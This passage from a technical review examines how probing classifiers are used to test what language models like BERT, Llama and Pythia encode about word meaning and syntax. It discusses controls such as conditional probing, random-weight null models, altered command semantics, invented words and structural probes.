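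The main reply addresses this gap. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compare an encrypted document with its plain text. Both carry the same information about the document's topic, since mutual information allows for unlimited work, including breaking the code. But the plain text is obviously more useful. Hewitt and colleagues therefore measure usable information, which depends on a chosen family of probes $\mathcal V$, such as all linear ones:

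$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to z)=H_{\mathcal V}(z)-H_{\mathcal V}(z\mid h)$$

Each $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average loss per label that any probe in the family can achieve. The probe doesn't receive the activation in the first term but does in the second. Processing can increase usable information, as decryption does. The choice of family is then in effect a hypothesis about the form in which the model stores the property, so a limit on the probe is part of the claim under test.

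Hewitt and colleagues also designed conditional probing, which controls for information inherited from the input. Researchers usually subtract the embedding's score from the activation's score, but this lowers a layer's result when the layer loses information that the embedding had, even if it has added something else. Conditional probing instead gives one probe the embedding and the activation together, and another the embedding with zeros in place of the activation. The difference between their scores measures what the activation adds to the embedding.

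Conditional probing helped to explain why ELMo's second layer had lower accuracy than the first but higher selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's results. Ordinary subtraction gives 0.20 bits of usable information about coarse part-of-speech tags for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the second layer's disadvantage therefore came from losing information about individual words, which the embeddings already supplied. In RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, part-of-speech information absent from the embeddings also lasted into much deeper layers than ordinary subtraction had suggested.

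*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revised the original position by measuring the information that a learner can extract from a limited number of examples. By this measure, processing can add information, but activations can also make predictions worse than they would be without them. BERT's activations did so when there were very few examples, because the learner overfit. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible probe, the original equality holds again.

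The equality is correct, but few researchers were asking only whether the information is present. The strongest probe is the right one for testing that claim, though the claim is almost certain to be true. A probe much more powerful than the model's next layer could give a misleading answer about whether that layer could easily read the information. The rival controls are also more similar than the dispute suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' baseline have very similar errors when both replace accuracy with cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the probe assigns to the correct label.

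### Networks with random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels whose activity predicted the photographs' emotional content. The researchers had deliberately tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) proposes a test for similar false discoveries in neural networks. The test replaces the salmon with a randomly weighted network, which serves as a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism under test.

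The researcher first probes the trained model and records a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as the probe's accuracy. They then create $B$ null models with the same architecture and different random weights, and repeat the whole procedure on each, training a new probe every time. This yields scores $T_1,\dots,T_B$. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $\#$ counts the null models that score at least as well as the trained one. If 3 out of 100 do, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 null models and 0.0099 for 100. Adding 1 to the top and bottom ensures that, if the trained model is no different from the null models, the p-value falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, however many null models the researcher uses.

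*The Dead Salmons* applies this test to three tasks, using 100 random networks as null models in each. The first task is to classify the sentiment of film reviews as positive or negative. Linear probes take as input the average activation for each of 1,000 sentences at every layer of BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at all layers. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew towards the later layers but was not statistically significant at any layer.

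The part-of-speech probes used individual words from 500 sentences. Every layer of BERT again scored far above a baseline that always chooses the most common tag. Only the middle layers scored significantly higher than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. An earlier study had presented success at this task as evidence that language models represent space. Here the null models kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above them. Probes were scored by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that they account for. The embeddings alone, before any layer had combined information from different tokens, gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. The random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained layers raised it slightly,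 and by the last layer their score was about 25 standard deviations above that of the random networks. So Pythia's layers add spatial information that a linear probe can read, but most of what the probe finds is already in the embeddings.

*The Dead Salmons* warns against reading a failed test as proof that the information is absent. The outer layers of BERT contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is available from the embeddings and survives random layers, so a probe can find it in the random networks too. The test therefore measures what training adds, and the result depends on which parts of the network the researcher randomises. A pass makes it hard to attribute the score to the probe itself or to an untrained network's handling of the input. But a model can also learn a proxy during training, or information that it never uses, and a probe that reads either would pass.

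The test is a small part of the work, which then develops a general theory of when evidence can rule out all but one explanation.

### The same symbols with different meanings

A probe may work out the answer itself from an accurate record of the input, and testing it on a random network cannot detect this. Jin and Rinard designed a control for this case in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023). They trained a language model from scratch on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid with commands such as "move" and "turnRight". Before each program, the model received five pairs of grids showing the world before and after the program ran. The training data did not include the states in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new grid pairs.

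Jin and Rinard then trained probes to predict those unseen states, which were the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. A probe with two hidden layers scored 82.3 out of 100 on a combined measure. This suggests that the model tracks the robot as it writes. But the activations might hold only a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to execute them.

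Random labels can't show whether a probe reads the robot's states from the activations or computes them from a stored list of commands, because they destroy the step-by-step structure that makes it possible to execute the commands. Jin and Rinard instead kept the programs and changed what the commands mean. In one version "turnLeft" and "turnRight" swap meanings, and in another all five commands change, so that "turnRight" moves the robot forward. They recomputed the robot's states under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict them from the original activations. If the activations hold only a list of commands, a probe should learn to execute it equally well under any of these meanings.

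| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The scores fell in every case, so the activations fit the original meanings better than the changed ones. But the most powerful probe lost only 6.2 points even when every command changed, so most of its score doesn't depend on the original meanings.

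The comparison is also flawed, because the new meanings may be harder to learn. When all the commands change, four of the five turn the robot, compared with two in the original. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) concede that their earlier baselines fall short. They argue that in a valid baseline, the new meanings must be at least as easy to probe as the old ones, whether the model was trained on the meanings being tested or on the other set. They met this condition by rotating the meanings of three commands, so that "turn right" means turn left, "turn left" means move and "move" means turn right. Command names are arbitrary to a model in training, so neither version is harder than the other.

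On the trained model's activations, all three types of probe still scored higher with the original meanings than with the new ones, but higher scores didn't come with a larger advantage. For states that also occur in the training data as the end of some program, the nonlinear probes scored about 48% to 51% with the original meanings and 12 to 15 points lower with the new ones. For states at steps where no training program ends, they scored about 52% to 58% with the original meanings and only 4 to 7 points lower with the new ones. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have been wrong about which states the model represents better.

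The result also depends on which new meanings are chosen. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the difference was indistinguishable from noise, because the robot usually follows a mirror image of its original path and the labels barely change. They do not count this against the model, since a probe can easily convert one set of labels into the other.

Of these controls, changing what the commands mean gives the best evidence that a model has learned more than a record of its input, although it doesn't show whether the model uses the robot's position to choose the next command. This control is also the hardest to apply to ordinary language. Researchers can replace English words with invented ones and keep the grammar, but that changes only the symbols, not the rules. Jin and Rinard doubt that a valid baseline exists for parts of speech, because nobody can say what English text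 would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

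## The evidence for word meanings

Saying that a language model encodes a lexical concept, such as *food*, means at least that its activations for food words share something that its activations for other words lack. More ambitious versions of the claim add that the activation reflects the right sense of the word in context, that it fits into a system of related concepts, or that the model uses it. The basic claim has better support than any similar claim about syntax, semantic roles or propositions, but evidence quickly becomes scarce for the more ambitious versions.

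The basic claim is also easier to defend than the others, because it holds even if a probe succeeds using only the input embeddings. If a probe for semantic roles succeeds that way, the model hasn't computed who did what to whom. But the model learned its embeddings in training, so a probe that reads *food* from the embedding of "bread" has still found part of a word's meaning in the model.

### Categories of words

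Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) ran a large early test on BERT in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*. They used words from Wikipedia labeled with 34 classes, such as food, location and organization. For example, "Apple" is an organization in "Apple stock rises" and a food in "Apple juice is healthy". For each class, they trained a probe with one hidden layer to decide whether a word belonged to it, and tested the probes on 44,250 words that were not in the training data.

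They first gave the probes a single vector per word, the same in every context:

| Vector for each word | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.27 |
| fastText, a set of static word vectors | 0.63 |
| BERT's input embeddings | 0.65 |
| GloVe, another set of static vectors | 0.68 |
| Static vectors trained on the same Wikipedia text | 0.79 |
| BERT's activations, averaged over the word's contexts (best layers) | 0.81 |

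Memorising labels helps a probe little with new words, so the difference between 0.27 and 0.65 must come from BERT's embeddings rather than the probe. But static vectors trained on the right text came within 0.02 of BERT's best result. Any system that learns which words occur near each other can learn much of what these probes find. Similarly, embeddings supplied most of the score in the place-coordinate probes on Pythia.

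Static vectors can't separate the two uses of "Apple", however. The nearest neighbours of "suit" among BERT's input embeddings include both "lawsuit" and "slacks". To measure what context adds, Zhao and colleagues probed the activation of each word in individual sentences. BERT's top layer reached 0.835 on their development data. For comparison, they averaged the fastText vectors of all the words in the sentence, which gave 0.71, and did the same with random vectors, which gave 0.64. (These scores count a word's class as correct if the probe is right in at least half of its contexts, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table.)

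The 0.64 is surprisingly high for random numbers, but each random vector still identifies a word, so the probe can learn from its labels that a word such as "speak" tends to occur near the names of languages. BERT's advantage over the two averages is better evidence that its layers contribute something, though the probe could still be using a proxy for the word's meaning. "Zande" can refer to a people or a language. In a sentence about the Azande who "speak Zande", the probe failed when BERT received only the word itself and succeeded when it also received two words on each side. BERT may have computed that "Zande" refers to the language here, or attention may only have copied some information about "speak" into the vector for "Zande", and the probe inferred the meaning from that.

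### Relations between words

A system of concepts also needs relations, such as the one between "robin" and "bird". Linguists call "bird" a hypernym of "robin" because it names a more general category. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, trained probes on BERT to recognise such pairs. Accuracy was above 90% when the probe had seen the specific word in training but not its hypernym. When it had seen neither, accuracy fell below 60%, close to guessing. In this case the probe seems to have learned the property from its training labels.

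However, Ettinger found in 2020 that BERT could reliably supply a noun's hypernym in fill-in-the-blank tests, as *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (2023) recounts.

Results on newer models disagree sharply. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, took pairs of nouns from different sentences and gave their final-layer activations, $h_w$ and $h_v$, to a probe that computes a score for each relation $r$:

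$$z_r=h_w^{\top}W_r\,h_v$$

The matrix $W_r$ holds a learned weight for each pair of numbers, one from each activation, and the probe chooses the relation with the highest score. No word in the test set appeared in training, even in another form. The final result is the probe's test score minus that of the same kind of probe trained on random vectors.

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) instead put both words into one short prompt, such as "The word A relates to B". They averaged the activations over the whole prompt and trained a linear probe on the averages. They used equal numbers of pairs from five classes, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table compares the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

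| Second word is | fastText, F1 above random (Cao and colleagues) | Llama, F1 above random (Cao and colleagues) | Llama, accuracy at best layer (Diera and Scherp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More general | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| More specific | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Opposite | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Same in meaning | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.74 |

Opposites are the easiest relation to identify in Diera and Scherp's study and among the hardest in Cao and colleagues'. Part of the gap is due to the measures, since accuracy on five balanced classes is bound to look better than an F1 score with a baseline subtracted. Cao and colleagues also had only 137 pairs of opposite senses, along with 500,000 unrelated pairs. The two designs also test different claims. In Cao and colleagues' data, the two words never appear in the same input, so the relation has to be recoverable from two separate vectors. Diera and Scherp's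 prompts contain both words, so attention can compare them before the probe is applied.

Shortcuts may also explain part of the 0.98. Diera and Scherp's filters on word length and characters would let through a pair like "happy" and "unhappy", where the prefix reveals the answer, and they report no static baseline to show how much accuracy such cues can produce. They also tested word order by reversing pairs. If "dog" followed by "animal" counts as hypernymy, the reversed pair should count as hyponymy. A probe that read a plain average of static vectors would give the same answer for both orders and get most of the reversed pairs wrong. On Llama, accuracy fell only from 0.88 to 0.81 for hypernyms, and from 0.89 to 0.65 for hyponyms. The embeddings alone can't explain that, so Llama's layers add some information about which word came first.

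For Llama, the identity of the word still matters more than its sentence. When Cao and colleagues replaced a word's activation with that of the preceding token, which removes the word but keeps the earlier context, the score for hypernyms fell by 0.17. When they disabled attention's ability to select relevant context, it fell by 0.06. (In ModernBERT, which also receives the words that follow, context mattered slightly more than the word.)

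Context can even make word vectors worse at capturing meaning. Cao and colleagues describe a 2021 study of BERT that compared sentences such as "we're going to the airport by coach" with versions ending in "bus" and "bicycle". The vector for "coach" should be closer to the one for "bus" than to the one for "bicycle", but across the test set the synonym was closer in fewer than half the cases. Static vectors did better.

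### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each activation by combining a few features from a large set it has learned. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept, which the individual numbers in an activation rarely do.

Diera and Scherp trained a probe on the features of autoencoders that had 32,768 features each. For each relation, they selected the 256 features in Llama that the probe weighted most heavily. They set these to zero in examples of the relation, or inserted them into unrelated pairs. Removing the features turned the probe's correct answer into a wrong one in 24% of examples for synonyms and 62% for opposites. Inserting them switched the probe's answer to the chosen relation for a net 66% to 79% of unrelated pairs. Changing the same number of random features had less than a tenth of the effect.

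This experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the features, though it looks like an intervention. Diera and Scherp chose the features because the probe relied on them, so the probe's answer was likely to change. They didn't measure the model's output, so they make no claim about the words it predicts. The experiment does show that under 1% of the features carry much of what the probe reads, but information that is present and unused could be just as concentrated.

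### What a noun does to its adjective

A French surgeon and a French carpenter are French in the same way, but a skilled surgeon and a skilled carpenter have different skills. If a model builds the meaning of an adjective in context, changing the noun should affect its activation for "skilled" more than its activation for "French". Goodale and Mascarenhas tested this on BERT and other models from the same period in *Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings*, using template sentences such as "Robert is a skilled surgeon".

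The activations for words like "skilled" did vary more from noun to noun. When only the person's name changed, the types of adjective no longer differed, so the extra variation came from the noun and not from just any change in the sentence.

Greater variation could still be haphazard. Goodale and Mascarenhas therefore trained linear probes to predict the adjective's final activation, either from its initial embedding alone or from its initial embedding and the noun's. This reverses the usual design, so the probe gets no labels for types of adjective and cannot memorise them. The table shows how much adding the noun's embedding improved the prediction, measured by cosine similarity (1 would be a perfect match in direction). The last three rows use invented nouns, which are artificial vectors that resemble noun embeddings but have no meaning.

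| Model and nouns | "French" type | "Tall" type | "Skilled" type | "Alleged" type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence model, real | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.113 |
| BERT-base, real | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| RoBERTa-large, real | −0.004 | −0.005 | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| Sentence model, invented | −0.035 | −0.008 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| BERT-base, invented | −0.039 | −0.023 | −0.012 | −0.030 |
| RoBERTa-large, invented | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.008 | −0.015 |

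The pattern that linguists would predict is clear only in the sentence model, a version of RoBERTa with extra training to match paraphrases. It is faint in BERT and absent in RoBERTa, where the embedding alone already gave a similarity of about 0.98 and left little room for improvement. With invented nouns, the pattern appears only in the sentence model. For that model, the result is evidence against inheritance from the input, because the embedding of "skilled" is the same before every noun. Stored associations with familiar nouns also have difficulty explaining it, but they remain a possible explanation for BERT. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that none of this shows that the models use the difference.

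### From words to phrases

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared what probes find about phrases with what models can do with those phrases. They tested twelve models from the Llama-2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families on three tasks. In AddOne, the model decides whether a sentence with an added adjective implies the original. For example, someone who set a new record set a record, but the arrest of an alleged thief may not be the arrest of a thief. In PLANE, the model decides whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. CompComb has 45 sets of words like "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat", and the model has to pick which of the last two is closer in meaning to the first.

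Linear probes for the first two tasks beat a random baseline across models and layers, as did a comparison of vector similarities for the third. The models' own answers were erratic. Llama-2-7B scored 78 out of 100 on AddOne, while its instruction-tuned version scored 18, and no model scored above 43 on PLANE. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode how adjectives and nouns combine but often fail to apply this in their answers, which would mean the information is present but unused.

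Both halves of that conclusion are open to doubt. Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE, the score a model would get by always giving the same answer if the examples were split evenly between two labels. Three scored exactly 78.49 on AddOne, which also fits a constant answer if about 85% of the examples share a label. So some of the good scores may reflect no more ability than the bad ones. And a model that gives the same answer to every test question might still use the information when it writes ordinary text.

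The same imbalance would make it easy for an AddOne probe to beat a random baseline. A probe could also learn that "alleged" usually blocks the inference and "new" doesn't, even if the model never combines either adjective with a noun. Static vectors would have been a better baseline, since they identify the adjective but can't combine it with the noun.

In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) intervened directly in the models. They merged the tokens of a word or phrase into one vector at a given layer, let the remaining layers run, and checked whether the model could still name a word from its definition. They reasoned that merging should do little harm if the model treats the word or phrase as a unit at that layer. They tested only definitions that the model had got right before the merging. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Llama-3-8B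 lost when they merged the tokens of each word, by averaging them or by keeping only the last one.

| Depth of the merge | Average of the pieces | Last piece only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of layers | 25.0 | 100.0 |
| 25% | 5.9 | 94.6 |
| 75% | 3.4 | 60.4 |
| 100% | 1.8 | 8.4 |

Merging does less damage in later layers, but this is weak evidence that units form gradually, because a late merge has fewer layers left to affect. It is also unclear what the last column measures. Merging shortened the definitions by only about 10%, so a total failure probably involves more than the loss of some word meanings.

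The controls are more informative. Aljaafari and colleagues merged tokens at 25% depth in a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Accuracy was 68.9% when the merged tokens belonged to the same word and 39.0% when they were grouped at random. In GPT-2 large, the figures were 92.3% and 37.0%. The models are therefore sensitive to word boundaries in a way that affects their output. This does not show that the merged vector works as a word meaning, since pieces of the same word may simply share more information than randomly grouped tokens do.

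Merging whole phrases severely reduced the models' performance when the task was to supply a synonym or hypernym. Aljaafari and colleagues infer that the models don't form stable phrase units at any particular layer but spread the processing over many layers. The same result could occur if a model has combined the phrase correctly but its later layers still need the separate tokens, for instance to locate a word by its position.

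The early-layer losses also matter for probing, because Zhao and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both averaged the pieces of a split word and gave the probe the average. A probe can be trained to decode such an average at any layer, but Llama lost a quarter of its correct answers when it was given averages in the early layers.

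## The evidence for syntax

Syntax is harder to probe than word meaning because it spans the whole sentence. Linguists often draw it as a dependency tree, in which each word except the top one is linked to the word it depends on. In "Lawyers saved the author", "saved" is at the top, "Lawyers" and "author" depend on it, and "the" depends on "author". *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced a probe that looks for entire dependency trees in a model's activations. Most later work on the question uses or criticises this probe.

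### Trees as distances

The structural probe treats a tree as a table of distances. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them:

| | Lawyers | saved | the | author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawyers** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **saved** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **the** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **author** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The table contains the whole tree apart from the direction of the links, since anyone can redraw it by linking every pair of words at distance 1. The probe therefore looks for a matrix $B$ that makes the squared distance between two words' activations match their distance in the tree:

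$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\approx d_T(i,j)$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the activations for words $i$ and $j$, and $d_T(i,j)$ is the number of links between them. Training adjusts $B$ to minimise the total error over all pairs of words in all training sentences, where $|s|$ is the length of sentence $s$:

$$\min_B\;\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(i,j)-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\Big|$$

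As an invented example, suppose activations had only four numbers:

| Word | Activation $h$ | $Bh$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | (1, 0, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| saved | (0, 0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0) |
| the | (0, 1, 1, 4) | (0, 1, 1) |
| author | (0, 1, 0, 9) | (0, 1, 0) |

The fourth number reflects something other than syntax. On the full activations, the closest pair is "saved" and "the", which are not linked in the tree. The matrix $B$ keeps the first three numbers and drops the fourth, and the squared distances then match the tree exactly. For example, the squared distance from "Lawyers" to "the" is $1^2+1^2+1^2=3$. The squares add up along a path because each link in the tree has its own direction.

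In practice the match is only approximate, and the same $B$ must work for every sentence. Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to recover each word's depth, its number of steps from the top of the tree, from the squared length $\lVert Bh\rVert^2$. (In the example, one matrix gives both distances and depths.) Depth provides the missing direction of each link, because the deeper of two linked words depends on the other.

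Hewitt and Manning scored the probe by connecting the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance, then counting the links that matched the human annotation. The sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal*.

| Source of the tree | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word embeddings, without context | 26.8 |
| No model: link each word to the next | 48.9 |
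| Average of the embeddings, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 |
| ELMo's embeddings plus one layer with random weights | 59.8 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

Linking each word to the next gets almost half of the links right, since many words depend on a neighbour. In "Lawyers saved the author", it gets two of the three links right. The random layer adds about 11 points, which Hewitt and Manning found came mostly from simple departures from this chain. Training accounts for at least another 17 points, so neither the probe's own learning nor the input embeddings can explain the full score. The information is also compact, since BERT-large's activations have 1,024 numbers but the score didn't improve when $B$ kept more than 64 or 128.

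How much syntax a probe finds also depends on how researchers train and score it. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) trained the same matrix to produce the right tree instead of the right distances. On a multilingual version of BERT, this gave more correct links in seven of nine languages, with a gain of 11.1 points in English. But the original probe did better in all nine languages on Hewitt and Manning's other measure, ranking pairs of words by their distance.

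### Invented words

A probe might find many links from word meanings alone. In a sentence with "ate", "pizza" and "Tuesday", a probe that has learned that foods go with eating can link "ate" to "pizza" without using grammar. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested for this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". In real sentences with known trees, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words whenever one of the right form was available. "The lawyer saves the author" might become "The blick glorps the snade". The tree stays the same, and so do the word endings and small words like "the", which are legitimate clues to syntax.

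The probes were trained on ordinary sentences and tested on both ordinary sentences and sentences with invented words, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. For the probe trained to produce trees, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points on the invented words. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than static word vectors combined with information about word position.

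The original structural probe did worse. Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the correlation between predicted and true distances, and compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and picks the most typical tree for the sentence's length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 fell to 0.580, below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

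These drops are good evidence that the probes use word meanings. They do not measure how much syntax the models encode, as Maudslay and Cotterell acknowledge, because a probe trained only on ordinary sentences may have learned to rely on meaning even if purely syntactic information was also available. A fairer test would also train the probe on invented words, but Maudslay and Cotterell didn't have enough of them. Invented words may also cause problems themselves, since they are rare or absent in a model's training data and the model probably splits many into unfamiliar pieces.

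Even a perfect score would leave out much of syntax. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if the links have no direction or label, and some are far more common than others. If each link has a direction and is labeled with one of the 36 types of relation in a standard scheme, there are over a billion possible trees.

### Distance and depth

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, looked for another proxy, the number of words between two words in the sentence. They trained structural probes, and an extended version that also recovers the direction and type of each link, on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large. They tested the probes on ordinary text and on 80,000 sentences built from templates.

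The probes were less accurate when linked words were farther apart. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", they were much less likely to link "mouse" to "moves" than when the words were adjacent. A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell for words deep in the tree. At a depth of ten, the trained probes were no better than distances between raw activations, without $B$.

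Depth in the syntax tree and distance in the sentence usually increase together, but not in nested clauses. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are adjacent, while "mouse" and "moves" are at opposite ends. The probes did better on the deeper pairs, so distance mattered more than depth.

The probes also failed on sentences as simple as "The keys to the cabinet are big". Hewitt and Manning had suggested that tree distance could explain how a model chooses "are" here, because "keys" is closer to the verb in the tree than "cabinet" is. Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* shows four example sentences in which a probe on BERT-large keeps the subject and verb close even as more nouns separate them. In Diego-Simón and colleagues' larger test, the probe tended to link the verb to both nouns and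 produced more wrong trees than right ones. It made more mistakes when the two nouns had the same grammatical number, so it was not simply choosing the nearest noun. The problem was less severe in BERT-large, whose activations for each word also reflect the words after it.

Language models usually give the correct verb form a higher probability in such sentences. If a model writes "are" because of "keys" while the probe also links "are" to "cabinet", the probe has missed at least part of the information the model used to choose the verb. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several reasons for the errors. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, so the probe may have learned to favour them. The model may store the tree in a form that no single matrix can recover, or it may not represent the structure accurately.

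The probes did about as well on words to which the model gave a low probability as on predictable ones, which seems to conflict with the results on invented words. Diego-Simón and colleagues infer from this finding that probes should do better with nonsense than with long or deep links. But an unexpected word in ordinary text still has a meaning that a probe can use to find the word it is linked to, and an invented word has no such meaning.

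### Two sentences with the same tree

"They wanted to annoy him" and "They seemed to annoy him" have identical dependency trees. Generative syntax, the tradition that began with Noam Chomsky, gives them different structures. Its trees include silent elements and have more nodes than the sentence has words. On one standard analysis, the phrase after "wanted" has an extra layer above "to annoy him" that the phrase after "seemed" lacks. Kennedy used this contrast in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) to ask whether activations hold more structure than a dependency tree.

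Kennedy trained structural probes on ordinary dependency trees, then applied them to 33,120 sentences built from six verbs like "want" and six like "seem". If the activations reflect only the dependency tree, the predicted distances should be the same for both types of sentence. If the activations reflect the extra layer, "They" should be farther from the words after "wanted" than from those after "seemed". The table shows averages over eight models from the BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families.

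| Pair of words | Links in the dependency tree | Predicted, "want" type | Predicted, "seem" type |
|---|---|---|---|
| They, annoy | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| They, to | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| They, him | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| annoy, him | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The first three distances are longer with "want", as the theory predicts, and the last, which is inside the phrase, is the same. The probe's training data did not include the structure being tested, so the probe could not have learned it from the labels.

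The result for "to" is the weak point. The extra layer of structure sits above "to", so the distance from "They" to "to" should grow in every model that represents that layer. In separate analyses of the eight models, the difference was statistically significant in only two, RoBERTa-large and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Kennedy suggests that "to" has so little meaning that its vector may encode structure differently. But if the effect is reliable only between words with meanings of their own, it may well be due to meaning rather than syntax.

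Semantic roles are an obvious candidate. In the first sentence, "they" refers to the people who want something and who would do the annoying. In the second, they do only the annoying, because "seemed" gives its subject no semantic role. A model that tracks these roles might place the words at different distances without any extra layer of syntax. Kennedy accepts that the results could reflect either difference, and argues that nobody should expect to separate syntax completely from semantics. That is a reasonable view of language, but it leaves the claim about generative trees open. Preliminary results on questions such as "What did she think he ate?" help more, because there too the predicted distance grew with the size of the phrase. If many unrelated constructions showed the same pattern, the meanings of "want" and "seem" would not be enough to explain it.

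### Rival ways to draw the tree

Linguists also disagree about how to draw dependency trees. Universal Dependencies (UD), a widely used scheme, links content words directly wherever it can. In "The lawyer has slept in the office", UD puts "slept" at the top, links "slept" to "office", and attaches "in" to "office". A rival scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), gives more weight to function words. It puts "has" at the top and links "slept" to "in", which links to "office".

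Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, trained structural probes for UD and SUD on BERT and ELMo in 13 languages. The probes recovered a good part of both kinds of tree. On BERT, they got 71% of links right with UD and 69% with SUD for Russian, and 51% and 46% for Chinese. On average, UD was ahead by 3 points at BERT's seventh layer and by 4 when the probe could combine all the layers. UD led by more than 10 points for Italian and Japanese in some layers, while SUD scored higher for Basque and Turkish in others.

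This could mean that the models organise sentences more as UD does. But SUD trees are usually deeper, and the average difference in depth predicted how strongly the results favoured UD in each language (a correlation of 0.82). To check whether SUD is simply harder to learn, Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers on both schemes, adjusting BERT's weights as well. The parsers did almost equally well, with 89.9% of links correct for UD and 89.6% for SUD. So the preference appears when a simple probe is trained on a frozen model. It may be due to how BERT arranges its information, or only to shallow trees being easier to fit with a single matrix.

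The two schemes also contain much of the same information, since the SUD trees in the experiment were converted from the UD trees. A model that stored either tree would give a probe most of what it needs to recover the other. A model that stored neither, but used a third structure from which both can be worked out, would give a probe most of what it needs to recover either one. This is the "used within another structure" explanation, and a high score for one scheme cannot rule it out.

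One way to avoid choosing a scheme is to use no labelled trees. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) measures how much hiding one word from BERT changes the model's output for another. It builds a tree from the strongest influences and describes the result as the "natural" syntax in BERT. In *What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, Buder-Gröndahl (2024) compared these trees with UD trees for English and found several major differences that match nothing in linguistic theory. A method that needs no labels may therefore recover a structure that no grammar describes, and Buder-Gröndahl questions whether human grammar is the right model for interpreting BERT.

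### What it means to represent a tree

Buder-Gröndahl argues in *Linguistic representations in large language models* that "the model represents this tree" is not a clear claim, although the disagreement about schemes depends on it being one. The claim is trivially true of language models on some readings and trivially false on others, and it is surprisingly hard to find a reading in between.

If the claim means only that some procedure can compute the tree from the activations, then by Pimentel and colleagues' argument about information, it is true of almost any model, even one with random weights. It is also true for UD, SUD and every other scheme that assigns trees to sentences by a fixed rule. If the claim means that the model contains the tree itself, with a symbol for each word and link, as a parser's output file does, then it is false, because an activation is a list of numbers.

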